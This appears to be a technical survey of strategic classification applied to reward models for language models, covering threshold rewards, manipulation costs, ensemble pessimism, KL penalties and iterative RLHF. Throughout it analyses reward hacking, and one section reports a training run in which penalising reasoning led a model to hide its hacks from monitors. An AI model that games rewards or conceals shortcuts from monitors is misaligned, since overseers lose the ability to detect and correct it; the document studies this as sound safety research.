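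The threshold theorem therefore corrects for a follower who responds too weakly to a correct reward, whereas a conservative reward is for a follower who may respond too strongly to an incorrect one. A designer who faces both problems would have to correct the utilities before applying the threshold.

### What the threshold reward achieved in tests

Wang and colleagues tested their rule on two methods that use the reward to steer a language model's choice of each next token without changing the model's weights. ARGS scores candidate tokens directly with the reward model. Controlled decoding trains a separate network to predict the reward of the finished response. The tests used two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3, and two sets of prompts.

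In the practical version of the rule, the reward follows an S-shaped curve centered on the bar instead of jumping from 0 to the cap. The hard threshold is best in theory, and it worked well with a small cap. With a large cap, it was not the best reward in practice. Making the curve steeper helped at first and then hurt, because a few tokens received large rewards and pulled the model too far from its usual text.

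The softened rule had the highest average reward in all six comparisons. Its gains over the unshaped reward ranged from 0.10 (3.23 to 3.33, for ARGS with Qwen3) to 0.32 (2.97 to 3.29, for ARGS with Llama 3). The researchers had first tuned β, the strength of the unshaped reward, so a badly chosen value does not explain the difference. Two further comparisons are missing because controlled decoding failed to improve on the plain Llama 3 model even before shaping.

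The same reward model that steered the responses also scored them, so these gains show better steering but not necessarily better answers. As a separate check, GPT-4 compared 300 pairs of responses for each baseline. It rated the new method's response at least as good as the baseline's in about 67% to 70% of cases on average, depending on the baseline. Ties count in the new method's favor, so two equally good methods would score above 50%, and the new method's advantage is smaller than it appears.

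Other tests address errors in the reward more directly. When the researchers raised the strength of an uncapped reward in ARGS, the average reward rose, but GPT-4 rated the responses at least as good as the unsteered model's in fewer than 40% of cases. A tight cap of 2 on each token's reward prevented this. But a cap alone is not enough for good steering. In one setting with controlled decoding, simply clipping the rewards gave an average of 2.96, compared with 3.10 for the unclipped reward and 3.37 for the softened threshold.

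Adding random noise to every reward barely changed the results (from 3.33 to 3.31 in one setting, and no change from 3.40 in another). Random noise is an easy test, because a policy cannot learn to exploit an error that changes every time. A harder test used one reward model to steer and another to judge. The softened threshold still came first in all three pairings, by 0.20 in one. In another, where the two reward models disagreed on 40% of response pairs, it beat the unshaped reward by only 0.06. It also came first with a 27-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues leave to future work the use of the rule in training, where the policy has much longer to find errors.

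### When the designer keeps revising the rule

In both the admissions game and the reward-shaping game, the designer moves once and the follower then adapts. A designer who keeps revising the rule may no longer be the first mover.

Zrnic and colleagues show that who leads depends on how fast each side adapts relative to the other. Suppose a company retrains its spam filter every few hours, while spammers rewrite their messages once a week. A message chosen to pass the current filter will face a different one within hours, so it makes more sense for spammers to choose the message that will do best after the filter has adapted to it. The spammers, who adapt more slowly, therefore lead, and the filter follows. Drivers on ride-sharing platforms have used the same logic by logging off in groups, waiting for the pricing algorithm to respond to the shortage, and returning when fares have risen.

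If the designer updates much more slowly than the subjects, the interaction settles at the outcome of the usual game, in which she leads. If she updates much faster, it settles at the outcome of the game in which the subjects lead. The proofs assume that subjects learn over time to do as well as the best fixed choice, given how the designer reacts.

The designer can do better as the follower, and sometimes both sides do. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, the designer predicts an outcome from a feature with a true coefficient of 1, and every subject can raise the feature by up to 2 to get a higher prediction.

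| | Rise in the feature | Coefficient the designer uses | Subjects' gain in prediction | Designer's extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Subjects lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When the designer leads, subjects take her coefficient as given and raise the feature as far as they can, so she relies on it very little. If the subjects lead instead, they hold back because they know a larger rise would make her trust the feature less. The order makes no difference if they can raise the feature by at most 1.

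This result depends on the designer's formula having no constant term. If everyone has the same reach, a constant term would let her keep the true coefficient and subtract the common rise from every prediction, which is the threshold shift. She would then have no extra loss whoever moves first, so she would gain nothing by letting the subjects lead.

Zrnic and colleagues also study a classification example where only undeserving subjects can game, and prove that neither side does worse when subjects lead. In simulations, having subjects lead showed a clear advantage when subjects could move far and at most half of them were deserving. The advantage disappeared when they could move only half as far, or when 90% were deserving.

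### When the reward model learns from the policy

In the simplest form of reward training, the reward model stays fixed, so its designer leads. Many developers instead retrain the reward model periodically on comparisons of the current policy's responses. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes two methods, STA-RLHF and SPAC, that make the language model the leader and the reward model the follower.

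According to Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, this reading fits when the developer trains the reward model nearly to convergence between policy updates. Each new reward model is then a best response to the policy's latest output, and a policy with foresight would account for how its responses change the next reward model. They show that such a policy acts as if it were maximizing the current reward plus a steering term, which measures how retraining on a response would change the policy's future rewards.

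For a reward model trained by squared error on true utilities, their formula can be rewritten as

effective reward = r(y) − s(y) · (r(y) − u(y))

Here s(y) measures how strongly retraining on response y affects the rewards of the policy's responses in general. Where s is positive, the effective reward of an overrated response is lower than r, in proportion to how overrated the response is. A policy with foresight would avoid exploiting the error because doing so would reveal it to the raters, and the next reward model would score the policy's responses lower. This is close to the aim of reward pessimism, except that the deduction depends on the actual error rather than the developer's doubt. It also requires raters who can recognize the true quality of a response. For some responses s can be negative, and the policy then gains by producing overrated ones.

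Ordinary training algorithms omit the steering term. They treat the current reward model as fixed, just as a subject in the usual classifier game treats the classifier, even though the reward model is about to change. The policy therefore leads without the foresight that Zrnic and colleagues assume a leader has. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. The policy moves toward responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses reinforces the errors. In their small-scale experiments, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true utility, so that more data could not correct it.

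Their remedy adds a penalty that approximates the missing term. The penalty prevented the collapse in simulations. It also produced better responses than ordinary retraining when they trained Llama-3.2-1B.

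## When the direction of manipulation is unknown

A threshold shift offsets gaming only if the designer knows how far subjects can raise their scores, which depends on the method they use. A writer who wants a high score might pad an answer with restated points or flatter the reader. The designer may know of both methods but not which one people will use.

### Why a threshold needs a direction

In the game that Hardt and colleagues describe, the manipulation cost determines how far the threshold shifts. When costs are separable, it also determines which score Jury should threshold, and a feature with no manipulation cost has no effect on the decision. With a different cost function, Jury would need to threshold a different score.

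A designer who keeps her own weighted score may have to raise the threshold much further when one feature becomes easier to manipulate. In the earlier admissions example, the score combined an essay and an exam, and each unit of improvement in the essay took 6 units of effort, which set the threshold shift at 0.20. If a writing assistant cuts that effort to 0.6, the shift grows to 2.0. At 0.06 it is 20, and at zero no finite threshold works, because every applicant can reach any score without effort.

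Raising the threshold is then the wrong remedy. Jury should drop the essay from the score and judge by the exam, even though she loses the information in honest essays. But to do this, she has to know that the essay is the feature that can be manipulated freely. If it could be either the essay or the exam, dropping both would leave her with nothing to judge by.

A manipulation method that takes no effort does less harm if its effect on the score is naturally limited. If flattery takes no effort but can add at most 0.60 to a score, the reach is 0.60 and a raised threshold still works.

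### A threshold set for padding

Suppose that true quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1, that gaming can raise a score above 1, and that the true standard is 0.55. Jury expects padding, which has a reach of 0.20, so it publishes a threshold of 0.75. Subjects use flattery instead, which takes a third as much effort per unit of score and so has a reach of 0.60.

Any answer with a true quality of at least 0.15 can now be accepted. Reaching the threshold takes only 0.83 for answer B, which has a quality of 0.50. It takes 1.83 for an answer with a quality of 0.20, which is still less than acceptance is worth.

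| Published threshold | Wrong verdicts if subjects pad | Wrong verdicts if subjects flatter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0% | 40% (accepts everyone above 0.15) |
| 0.95 | 20% (rejects up to 0.75) | 20% (accepts everyone above 0.35) |
| 1.15 | 40% (rejects up to 0.95) | 0% |

For any threshold between 0.75 and 1.15, the two error rates add up to 40%. A Jury who wants to limit the worst case publishes 0.95 and misjudges 20% of subjects either way. A Jury who wants the fewest errors on average publishes 0.75 if she thinks padding is more likely and 1.15 if she thinks flattery is.

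She could also assume that everyone can use both methods, which brings back the case of several known costs. Subjects would then choose flattery because it has the lower cost, and she would publish a threshold of 1.15. If only padding is possible, that threshold wrongly rejects 40% of subjects.

### Learning which moves are possible

Jury might instead try to learn from data how subjects manipulate their features. Learning theorists often represent the possible manipulations with a *manipulation graph*. Each point in the graph is a possible set of features, and an arrow runs from x to x′ if a subject with features x would find the move to x′ worth its cost. The graph shows which moves are worthwhile but not how much they cost.

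Lechner and Urner (2022), in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, ask how much harm a wrong graph does. They count a subject as a loss in two cases: if the classifier misjudges the subject's features as written, or if it rejects those features but would accept others within reach. A deserving applicant who has to pad therefore counts as a loss too, so this measure partly reflects the social burden of a high threshold. Their bound is

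true loss ≤ error on features as written + share of subjects with a worthwhile move in the assumed graph + distance between the graphs

For each classifier the designer might use, some share of subjects are rejected but can get in under only one of the two graphs. The distance between the graphs is the largest such share.

Suppose Jury assumes padding, subjects flatter, and the threshold is 0.75. The first two terms are 0.20 each, because everyone between 0.55 and 0.75 deserves acceptance but has to pad. The graphs disagree about everyone between 0.15 and 0.55, so the distance is 0.40. The bound is then 0.80, and the true loss is 0.60. If Jury had assumed the right method but misjudged its reach as 0.20 instead of 0.22, the distance would be only 0.02. The theorem limits the harm from small errors in the reach, but it gives little protection against assuming the wrong method.

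Lechner and Urner also prove that a designer can learn a good approximate graph from a single batch of data, without publishing any classifier. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, if the designer's classifiers and candidate graphs are not too varied. However, each example must list every set of features that the subject could have moved to, and an admissions office rarely knows everything an applicant might have done.

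In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024), the designer needs to see only one move per subject. The setting is close to the padding-or-flattery problem, because the designer has a finite list of candidate graphs and does not know which is true. The main result assumes that the true graph is on the list and applies to everyone, that each subject has at most k possible moves, and that some available classifier would judge everyone correctly after gaming.

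1. She looks at a subject's original features.
2. She publishes a probing classifier that accepts everything except those features. The subject has to move to get in, and picks one of the possible moves at random.
3. She records the move and the correct verdict, and repeats this with new subjects.
4. She chooses a graph and a classifier that together fit every recorded move and verdict. If several pairs fit, she takes the one whose graph gives the sampled subjects the fewest moves.

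The last step needs the preference for fewer moves because a graph that allows every move would fit any data. Leaving out some logarithmic factors, the number of subjects she needs is about

(v · log k + k · log m) / ε

Here m is the number of candidate graphs, and v is the VC-dimension, which measures how varied the available classifiers are. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid the dependence on log m.

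A long list of graphs therefore adds little. If any combination of 20 methods might be possible, the list has about a million graphs, but log m is only 14. The guarantee weakens if no pair fits the data perfectly, since the error can then be up to k times that of the best pair. It also doesn't cover methods missing from the list.

The problem is harder when different people can make different moves. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) first assumes that everyone's moves follow one known measure of distance, but each person has a private limit on how far they move. The designer has n candidate classifiers, one of which is always right after gaming, and sees each person's original features before publishing a classifier.

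For each remaining candidate, she computes how far the subject would have to move to be accepted, and she publishes the one with the median distance. If it wrongly rejects a deserving subject, that subject could not have reached any candidate at the same distance or farther, so she eliminates those. If it wrongly accepts an undeserving subject, she eliminates every candidate at the same distance or closer. Each mistake removes at least half the candidates. With 1,024 candidates, she makes at most 10 mistakes.

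This method fails if subjects' moves follow no common distance. A subject who cannot reach one classifier may still be able to reach another that looks further away, so a mistake no longer eliminates half of the candidates. Shao and colleagues prove that, even if the designer sees both the original and the changed features, the number of examples needed can grow roughly in proportion to n/ε, which is about as slow as trying the classifiers one at a time.

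These results suggest that an unknown reach is much less of a problem than an unknown direction. A designer who knows how hard each kind of manipulation is relative to the others can cope without knowing each person's limit. If she has only a list of possible directions, she can find the right one as long as everyone shares it. If the direction varies from person to person, she may have to learn by trial and error.

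### Whether training runs can replace repeated deployments

The methods of Cohen and colleagues and of Shao and colleagues both require repeated deployments. The designer publishes a classifier, sees the response, learns the correct verdict and publishes another.

Reward training can supply observations of this form. The developer publishes a reward, the optimizer adjusts the policy, and people judge the new responses. The developer can also easily observe the original features by sampling responses from the reference policy before training. Since there is one optimizer, the developer's situation is closer to the case with a shared graph than to the one in which every subject has different moves.

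The number of deployments required is a problem, though. Suppose there are a million candidate graphs, each subject has at most five moves, and the permitted error is 0.1. Then k · log m / ε is about 700, ignoring constants and the other term. Few developers could afford 700 full training runs. A single run produces responses to thousands of prompts, but these don't count as independent deployments because they all come from one policy trained on one reward.

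Cohen and colleagues also assume that subjects pick at random among the moves that would get them accepted, or at least follow a rule that stays fixed once learning ends. An optimizer instead tends toward the moves that raise the score most. If flattery adds 0.60 to the score and padding adds 0.20, training runs may produce mostly flattery, and the developer may see little padding until flattery is no longer rewarded. Repeated runs can therefore reveal one exploit after another, but the theorems do not guarantee that a few runs will reveal them all.

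### Disagreement in place of a named direction

If an ensemble's members disagree about the responses that an exploit produces, a conservative reward lowers those responses' scores, even if the developer never listed the exploit or saw anyone use it.

Suppose ten reward models agree about an answer as written. For each unit of flattery, eight of them add 0.75 to its score and two add nothing. With s units, the mean rises by 0.60s and the variance is 0.09s². Under the variance rule with λ = 5, the net gain from flattery is

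0.60s − 0.45s²

The gain rises to 0.20 at two thirds of a unit of flattery and then falls. Beyond one and a third units, the reward is lower than it would be with no flattery. This limit holds even if flattery takes no effort, the case where no finite threshold works, because the mean grows in proportion to the amount of flattery while the variance grows with its square. The same calculation applies to any feature whose effect the members disagree about.

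But if all ten models add 0.20 for padding, the variance does not change and padding keeps its full gain. With an ensemble, designers have to ask which exploits the members disagree about instead of which ones are profitable.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) gives this idea some support for length. In its experiments, wordiness in the correct math solution helped one of the five reward models and hurt the other four, so an ensemble of these models would probably disagree about a padded solution. But these models were built separately. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only in their random seeds, so they may well agree about length.

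The argument is weaker for flattery, because the preference for it may come from the raters. If raters favor answers that agree with them, every model trained on their comparisons can learn to do the same, and the ensemble members then share an error instead of disagreeing. The comparisons of math solutions do not show whether this happens. A direct test would add praise to a fixed set of answers and measure whether the members' scores diverge.

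### When pressure on one exploit favors another

A developer who knows about padding can deduct points for it directly. But the probabilities of all responses must add up to one, so any probability that padded responses lose goes to other responses, which may include other exploits.

Suppose the reference policy gives 49.5% of its probability to the honest Answer A, 49.5% to the padded Answer B and 1% to a flattering version of B. Their mean scores are 0.60, 0.70 and 1.10, and β is 0.1. As before, the ten reward models all score padding the same way but score one unit of flattery differently, so the lowest score any of them gives the flattering version is 0.50.

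| Correction | Answer A | Padded B | Flattering B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean score) | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.20 off padded answers | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| Minimum of the ten models | 27% | 73% | 0.2% |
| Both | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |

Deducting 0.20 for padding nearly eliminates it, but three quarters of the lost probability goes to flattery, so average true quality barely improves, from 0.515 to 0.523. Taking the minimum of the models' scores removes flattery but leaves the policy producing padded answers 73% of the time. The honest answer becomes the most likely one only when the developer uses both corrections, the deduction for the exploit she can name and the minimum for the exploit on which the models disagree.

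A training run at Google is a real example of behavior changing form under a penalty. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

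During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in terminology would then have been a badly misleading measure of how much hacking had changed.

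In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional hacking, because the comparison Cheng quotes covers only what the model wrote.

The result also differs from the padding example because the model kept taking shortcuts but wrote about them less, rather than replacing one exploit with another. This is a particular problem for a developer who does not know which exploit a policy will use, since the model's written reasoning is one place where the developer might discover it. According to the safety report, as quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that the model's reasoning remains useful for monitoring.

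## When no cost of manipulation is written down

In the admissions game, the manipulation cost determines how far the threshold should rise. If Jury doesn't know this cost, she knows that she should raise the threshold but not by how much. Developers of language models are usually in this position, because nobody has written down what it costs a policy to pad an answer.

### What a small error in the cost can do

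The designers in the previous section could learn how subjects respond by publishing one classifier after another. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study a designer, such as a financial regulator, who can publish only one and so has to guess the cost of manipulation. They assume this cost depends on a weighted distance between a subject's old and new features. Their first theorem shows that any error in the guessed weights can ruin accuracy on some population.

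Take two different costs and any share ε of deserving subjects, up to one half. The theorem constructs a population with these properties:

- For each cost, some classifier judges everyone correctly.
- Any classifier that is perfect under the cost with the longer reach misjudges a share ε of subjects under the other cost.
- Any classifier that is perfect under the cost with the shorter reach misjudges a share 1 − ε under the other cost.

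The proof places the deserving subjects just above the true standard and the undeserving ones just below it, with a gap between them smaller than the difference between the two reaches. In the running example, suppose 10% of subjects have a quality of 0.552 and deserve acceptance, while the other 90% have a quality of 0.548 and do not. If the reach is 0.20, a threshold of 0.75 separates them perfectly. If the reach is actually 0.19, the deserving subjects get no higher than 0.742, so they all fail and the error is 10%. If Jury makes the opposite mistake and publishes 0.74 when the reach is 0.20, every subject passes and the error is 90%.

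Few real populations cluster so tightly around the standard. If quality were evenly spread between 0 and 1, the same mistake would affect only 1% of subjects.

The second theorem uses a more natural population. Half the subjects deserve acceptance, and the features of each half follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction. Let D be the distance from the center of each half to the best boundary without gaming, and let e be the distance by which a wrong cost misplaces the boundary. The wrong cost then adds

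Φ(D/σ) − ½·[Φ((D − e)/σ) + Φ((D + e)/σ)]

to the error rate, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D at 2σ, the right cost gives an error of 2.3%. Misplacing the boundary by half a standard deviation raises the error to 3.7%, by one to 8%, and by two to 25%. Small misplacements therefore do little harm here, much less than the first theorem might suggest.

A small error in the cost of manipulation can badly misplace the threshold. The reach is inversely proportional to the unit cost, so an error of a given size matters most for the features that are easiest to change. If acceptance is worth 1, mistaking a unit cost of 10 for 9.99 changes the reach by 0.0001, but mistaking 0.10 for 0.09 changes it by 1.1.

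### Why a cautious guess can also fail

A designer who is unsure of the cost of gaming might assume one that is probably too low. She would then overestimate the reach of gaming and publish a threshold that is too high. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that this seemingly safe choice can also fail, because some gaming corrects the classifier's own mistakes.

For example, applicant A has to pad to reach a published threshold of 0.75. If padding costs 20 per unit rather than the assumed 10, A can reach at most 0.70, and Jury rejects a deserving applicant. The correct threshold of 0.65 would have let A in and kept B out.

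A designer who assumes that gaming is easy keeps out undeserving subjects but wrongly rejects some deserving ones, and so may end up worse off if both kinds of error count.

Reward pessimism has a similar limit. In Zhu and colleagues' proof, the chosen policy's loss is at most the amount by which the method underrates the best policy. Once the confidence set contains the true weights, enlarging it only weakens that guarantee.

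Suppose a new kind of answer, C, has a true quality of 0.80. An ensemble gives it a mean score of 0.80 with a variance of 0.01, while all the members score the familiar Answer A at 0.60. The reference policy produces each half the time, and β is 0.1. Without a deduction, the trained policy gives C 88% of the time. The variance rule with λ = 5 lowers this to 82%, which reduces quality slightly in exchange for some protection. With λ = 50, the policy gives C only 5% of the time, and average quality falls to 0.61, from 0.78 without a deduction. Disagreement among reward models can indicate an exploit, but it can also indicate a good answer of a kind that was rare in the data.

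### Planning for a range of costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose that the designer specify a set of plausible costs, with a minimum and maximum for each feature, and choose the classifier with the best worst-case result over that set. Their loss adds the full reach of manipulation to everyone's score, then penalizes wrong classifications and narrow margins.

For a given classifier, the cost affects this loss only through the reach. Their algorithm sorts the training examples and works through the possible reaches to find the worst one. The search can be simpler, because each subject's loss is a convex function of the reach. The average loss is therefore convex too, and its maximum lies at one end of the range. The designer needs to check only the lowest and highest manipulation costs that the set allows.

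In the example with padding and flattery, the threshold with the best worst case lay midway between the two extremes. The same holds if the reach lies somewhere between 0.10 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.75 then misjudges at most 10% of subjects, while 0.85, which is set for the longest reach, can misjudge 20%. The middle is best only because quality is evenly spread. If there were twice as many subjects just above the standard as just below it, wrongful rejections would add up faster, and the best threshold would drop to about 0.72.

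The loss is hard to minimize directly because gaming by deserving subjects makes it non-convex. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld fix this by adding a penalty on the dual norm of the weights, the quantity that sets the threshold shift for linear scores. The penalty favors classifiers whose scores are hard to move. With it, the gap between their algorithms' result and the best worst-case result shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

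The guarantee covers only costs inside the set. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that performance would decline gradually outside it. Widening the set covers more costs but worsens the best achievable worst-case performance.

The published rule may also change the costs. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm whose decisions affect how hard manipulation is. In its numerical experiments, a classifier that accounted for this effect made manipulation harder and was more accurate than one that ignored it. Developers of language models have more control than this firm because they set one possible cost.

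### The KL penalty as a cost

The KL penalty is the most obvious candidate for a policy's manipulation cost. It appears in the policy's objective, in the same units as the reward, and its size for a given exploit follows from the solution in the first section. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) writes that solution in logarithms:

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant

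Suppose the reference policy uses an exploit with probability p, and the exploit's reward is higher than that of all other responses by Δ. Subtracting the equation for the other responses from the equation for the exploit gives

log odds of the exploit = log(p/(1 − p)) + Δ/β

The odds are even when the right-hand side is zero, so the advantage needed is

Δ = β·log((1 − p)/p) ≈ β·log(1/p)

If the reference policy uses an exploit once in 10,000 responses and β is 0.1, the exploit would have to earn about 0.92 more reward than other responses before the trained policy used it half the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is almost the whole range.

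A policy that always used the exploit would have a KL divergence of log(1/p) and incur a penalty of β·log(1/p), which plays the same role as an applicant's cost c(x, x′) of moving from x to x′. Here p is the total probability of all versions of the exploit, so the penalty is the same for a thousand variants that each have a probability of one in 10 million as for a single exploit with a probability of one in 10,000.

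| Probability of the exploit | Advantage needed, β = 0.1 | Advantage needed, β = 0.001 | Responses for an even chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.46 | 0.005 | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.009 | 6,931 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.84 | 0.018 | 69 million |

The penalty becomes infinite only if p is exactly zero. In that case, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, it rules the response out.

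Unlike an admissions office, the developer knows this cost exactly, at least for an exploit whose frequency she can measure. But the cost depends on how rare a response is, which has little to do with how much harm it does. Padding is common in ordinary writing, so the penalty hardly discourages it. In the running example, the reference policy pads half the time, so padding needs no reward advantage to reach even odds. An ingenious correct proof receives the same penalty as an equally rare way of cheating a test, and raising β increases the penalty for both.

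This side effect can be large. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small language model with six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 and compared the results with a method that replays verified solutions. On the MathIR tasks, the model with β at 0.3 solved 21% of problems within eight attempts, against 82% for replay. On the PantryPlan tasks, the model with the same β solved 83%, against 80% for replay, and its solutions were much more varied. The starting model's solutions were already varied on PantryPlan, so staying close to it did no harm.

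### Whether developers still use the penalty

Published recipes for training reasoning models treat the KL penalty differently. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, keeps it but varies its strength by subject, and finds that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training settings close to those of earlier DeepSeek models, which suggests the same practice. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, removes the penalty from reasoning training to speed up improvement. *Learning When to Think* (2026) also sets β to zero, so that the model can discover behaviors that the starting model rarely produces, such as stopping its reasoning early. A penalty of β·log(1/p) is largest for such rare behaviors.

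*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tested this choice directly by continuing to train a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model with β at either 0.001 or zero. With the penalty, the policy moved rapidly back toward the reference policy, and its score on a mathematics competition stopped improving. The formula above would not predict such a strong pull from such a small coefficient. It describes a fully optimized policy, so it is only a rough guide to a given training run.

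Removing the penalty can also make training worse. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), models trained from scratch on rewards given only at the end of a task got worse over time without it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which analyzes training on an unreliable automatic checker, proves that without a penalty the share of bad responses goes to either zero or one. Any positive β keeps the share strictly between the two, but a very small β can still leave it arbitrarily close to one.

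The penalty in *Target Policy Optimization* measures distance from a recent version of the policy instead of a fixed starting point, and this makes exploits much cheaper. If the developer optimizes fully and then resets the reference to the new policy, k rounds of training give

π ∝ π_ref·exp(k·r/β)

The advantage needed for even odds is then β·log(1/p)/k, which falls from 0.92 to 0.09 after ten rounds. Such a penalty can keep training stable but do little to stop a slow drift toward an exploit.

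### The search for an exploit

Even without a KL penalty, training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has sampled it. The last column of the table shows how many responses this takes. *GLM-5* reports groups of 32 responses and batches of 32. If that means 32 responses to each of 32 prompts, one training step produces 1,024 responses, and an exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 appears about once in ten steps. An exploit with a probability of one in 100 million would take about 100,000 steps to appear if its probability stayed the same.

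For very rare exploits, the search needed to find them is a much stronger barrier than the KL penalty. Making an exploit 10,000 times rarer multiplies that search by 10,000 but only doubles the penalty in the table.

However, searching for an exploit differs from a manipulation cost. A subject gives up on manipulation if its cost exceeds the benefit, whereas training draws the same number of responses whether or not an exploit is worth finding, and the developer pays for them. The search is also mostly needed only once, because an exploit becomes more common as soon as training reinforces it.

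The first sighting can have a large effect. Many reasoning models learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws a group of responses to the same prompt and reinforces each one according to its *advantage*:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one response in a group of 32 finds an exploit and the other 31 all receive the same lower score, its advantage is more than 5, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 0.61 and 0.60, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. A deduction that cancels most of the exploit's gain would therefore leave its advantage unchanged, and only a deduction larger than the gain would reverse it.

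### Reward lost elsewhere

An exploit may also lower the reward in some other way. For example, padding makes an answer longer, and the developer can penalize length. *DeepSeek-V4* applies a different length penalty to each of the model's reasoning modes. These penalties are meant to control how long the model reasons, but a length penalty also explicitly penalizes padding, which is one kind of gaming.

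In the admissions game, acceptance is a single prize, so an applicant facing a constant cost per unit stops when going further would cost more than acceptance is worth. A policy, however, gains from every extra point of score. If each padded word adds 0.0010 to the score and the penalty subtracts 0.0008, every word yields a net gain of 0.0002, and these two terms set no limit on padding. If the penalty is 0.0012, every padded word yields a net loss. A constant penalty therefore turns padding on or off, and it does not produce a reach from which the developer could compute a threshold shift. The penalty also applies to useful words, so at 0.0012 per word, an answer that needs 200 more words to be correct loses 0.24.

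Combining several kinds of reward can impose a similar penalty without naming the exploit. *GLM-5* uses fixed rules, reward models that output a score, and language models that write evaluations. It describes the scoring models as easier to hack and the written evaluations as more robust but noisier. An answer that exploits one of them may lose reward under the others. Of the three candidates, lost reward comes closest to tracking harm, but only if some part of the reward measures the harm. For example, a fact-checker would penalize flattery that endorses a false claim but not praise for a user's taste.

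### When some subjects pay less than others

Even a designer who knows every cost cannot set one threshold that suits two groups with different reaches, as an earlier example showed. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) consider an advantaged group with low costs and a disadvantaged group with high ones. They prove that the designer's best threshold lies between the two groups' ideal thresholds, however she weighs the two kinds of error. Within that range, she wrongly accepts only members of the advantaged group and wrongly rejects only members of the disadvantaged one.

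In the earlier example, with reaches of 0.20 and 0.10, the range runs from 0.65 to 0.75. If the groups are equally large and quality is evenly spread, every threshold in the range gives the wrong result for 5% of subjects, and the choice of threshold only affects which group bears the errors.

Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing the disadvantaged group's manipulation costs sometimes makes both groups worse off and benefits only the designer. Suppose the designer cares most about wrongful rejections and publishes a threshold of 0.65. A subsidy then cuts the disadvantaged group's cost from 20 to 13.3 per unit, so its reach grows to 0.15, and she raises the threshold to 0.70. Getting in used to cost a member of this group with a quality of 0.60 1.00, and now costs 1.33. Members of the advantaged group also have to manipulate more, and those between 0.45 and 0.50 no longer get in, while the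 designer makes fewer errors than before.

In reward training, the cost of the same behavior can differ between prompts because the reference policy produces it more readily on some than on others. Suppose an exploit has an advantage of 0.50 and β is 0.1. The trained policy uses the exploit 89% of the time on prompts where the reference policy uses it 5% of the time, but 13% of the time on prompts where the reference policy uses it 0.1% of the time. The same rates would apply to an honest improvement with the same advantage. A single β can thus let an exploit through on one prompt and suppress a good answer on another, which resembles the two errors that Hu and colleagues describe.

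### What a flatter reward would be

Differences in gaming ability also affect how strongly a designer should respond to a score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a designer who gives out something by degrees, such as a scholarship or a search ranking, and wants the amount to match each subject's natural score. She uses a rule with slope b:

amount = b · observed score + constant

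A steeper rule makes gaming more rewarding. Each further rise in the score costs more than the last, so subjects stop at

observed score = natural score + m · b · gaming ability

where m measures how easy the score is to manipulate in general. If everyone has the same gaming ability, the constant can offset the common rise, as a threshold shift does. If abilities differ, no constant can remove the distortion.

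In their main example, natural scores and gaming abilities are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and m is 1. With the best constant, the average squared error is (1 − b)² + b⁴. The first term comes from responding too little to real differences, and the second comes from responding to gaming.

| Rule | Slope | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best rule to commit to | 0.59 | 0.29 |
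| Rule that best fits the data it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Rule that would be right without gaming | 1 | 1.00 |

A designer who keeps refitting her rule to the latest data may settle at a slope of 0.68. She would do better to commit to 0.59, even though refitting to the resulting data would give 0.74. Lowering the slope slightly from 0.68 barely worsens the fit to the current data, but it reduces gaming and so makes the data noticeably more informative. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best slope is lower than any positive slope at which refitting would settle. It also approaches zero as the score becomes easier to manipulate. However, if the best gamers tend to have the lowest natural scores and gaming is limited, the best slope can exceed 1, because gaming then compresses the real differences and the designer has to stretch them back out.

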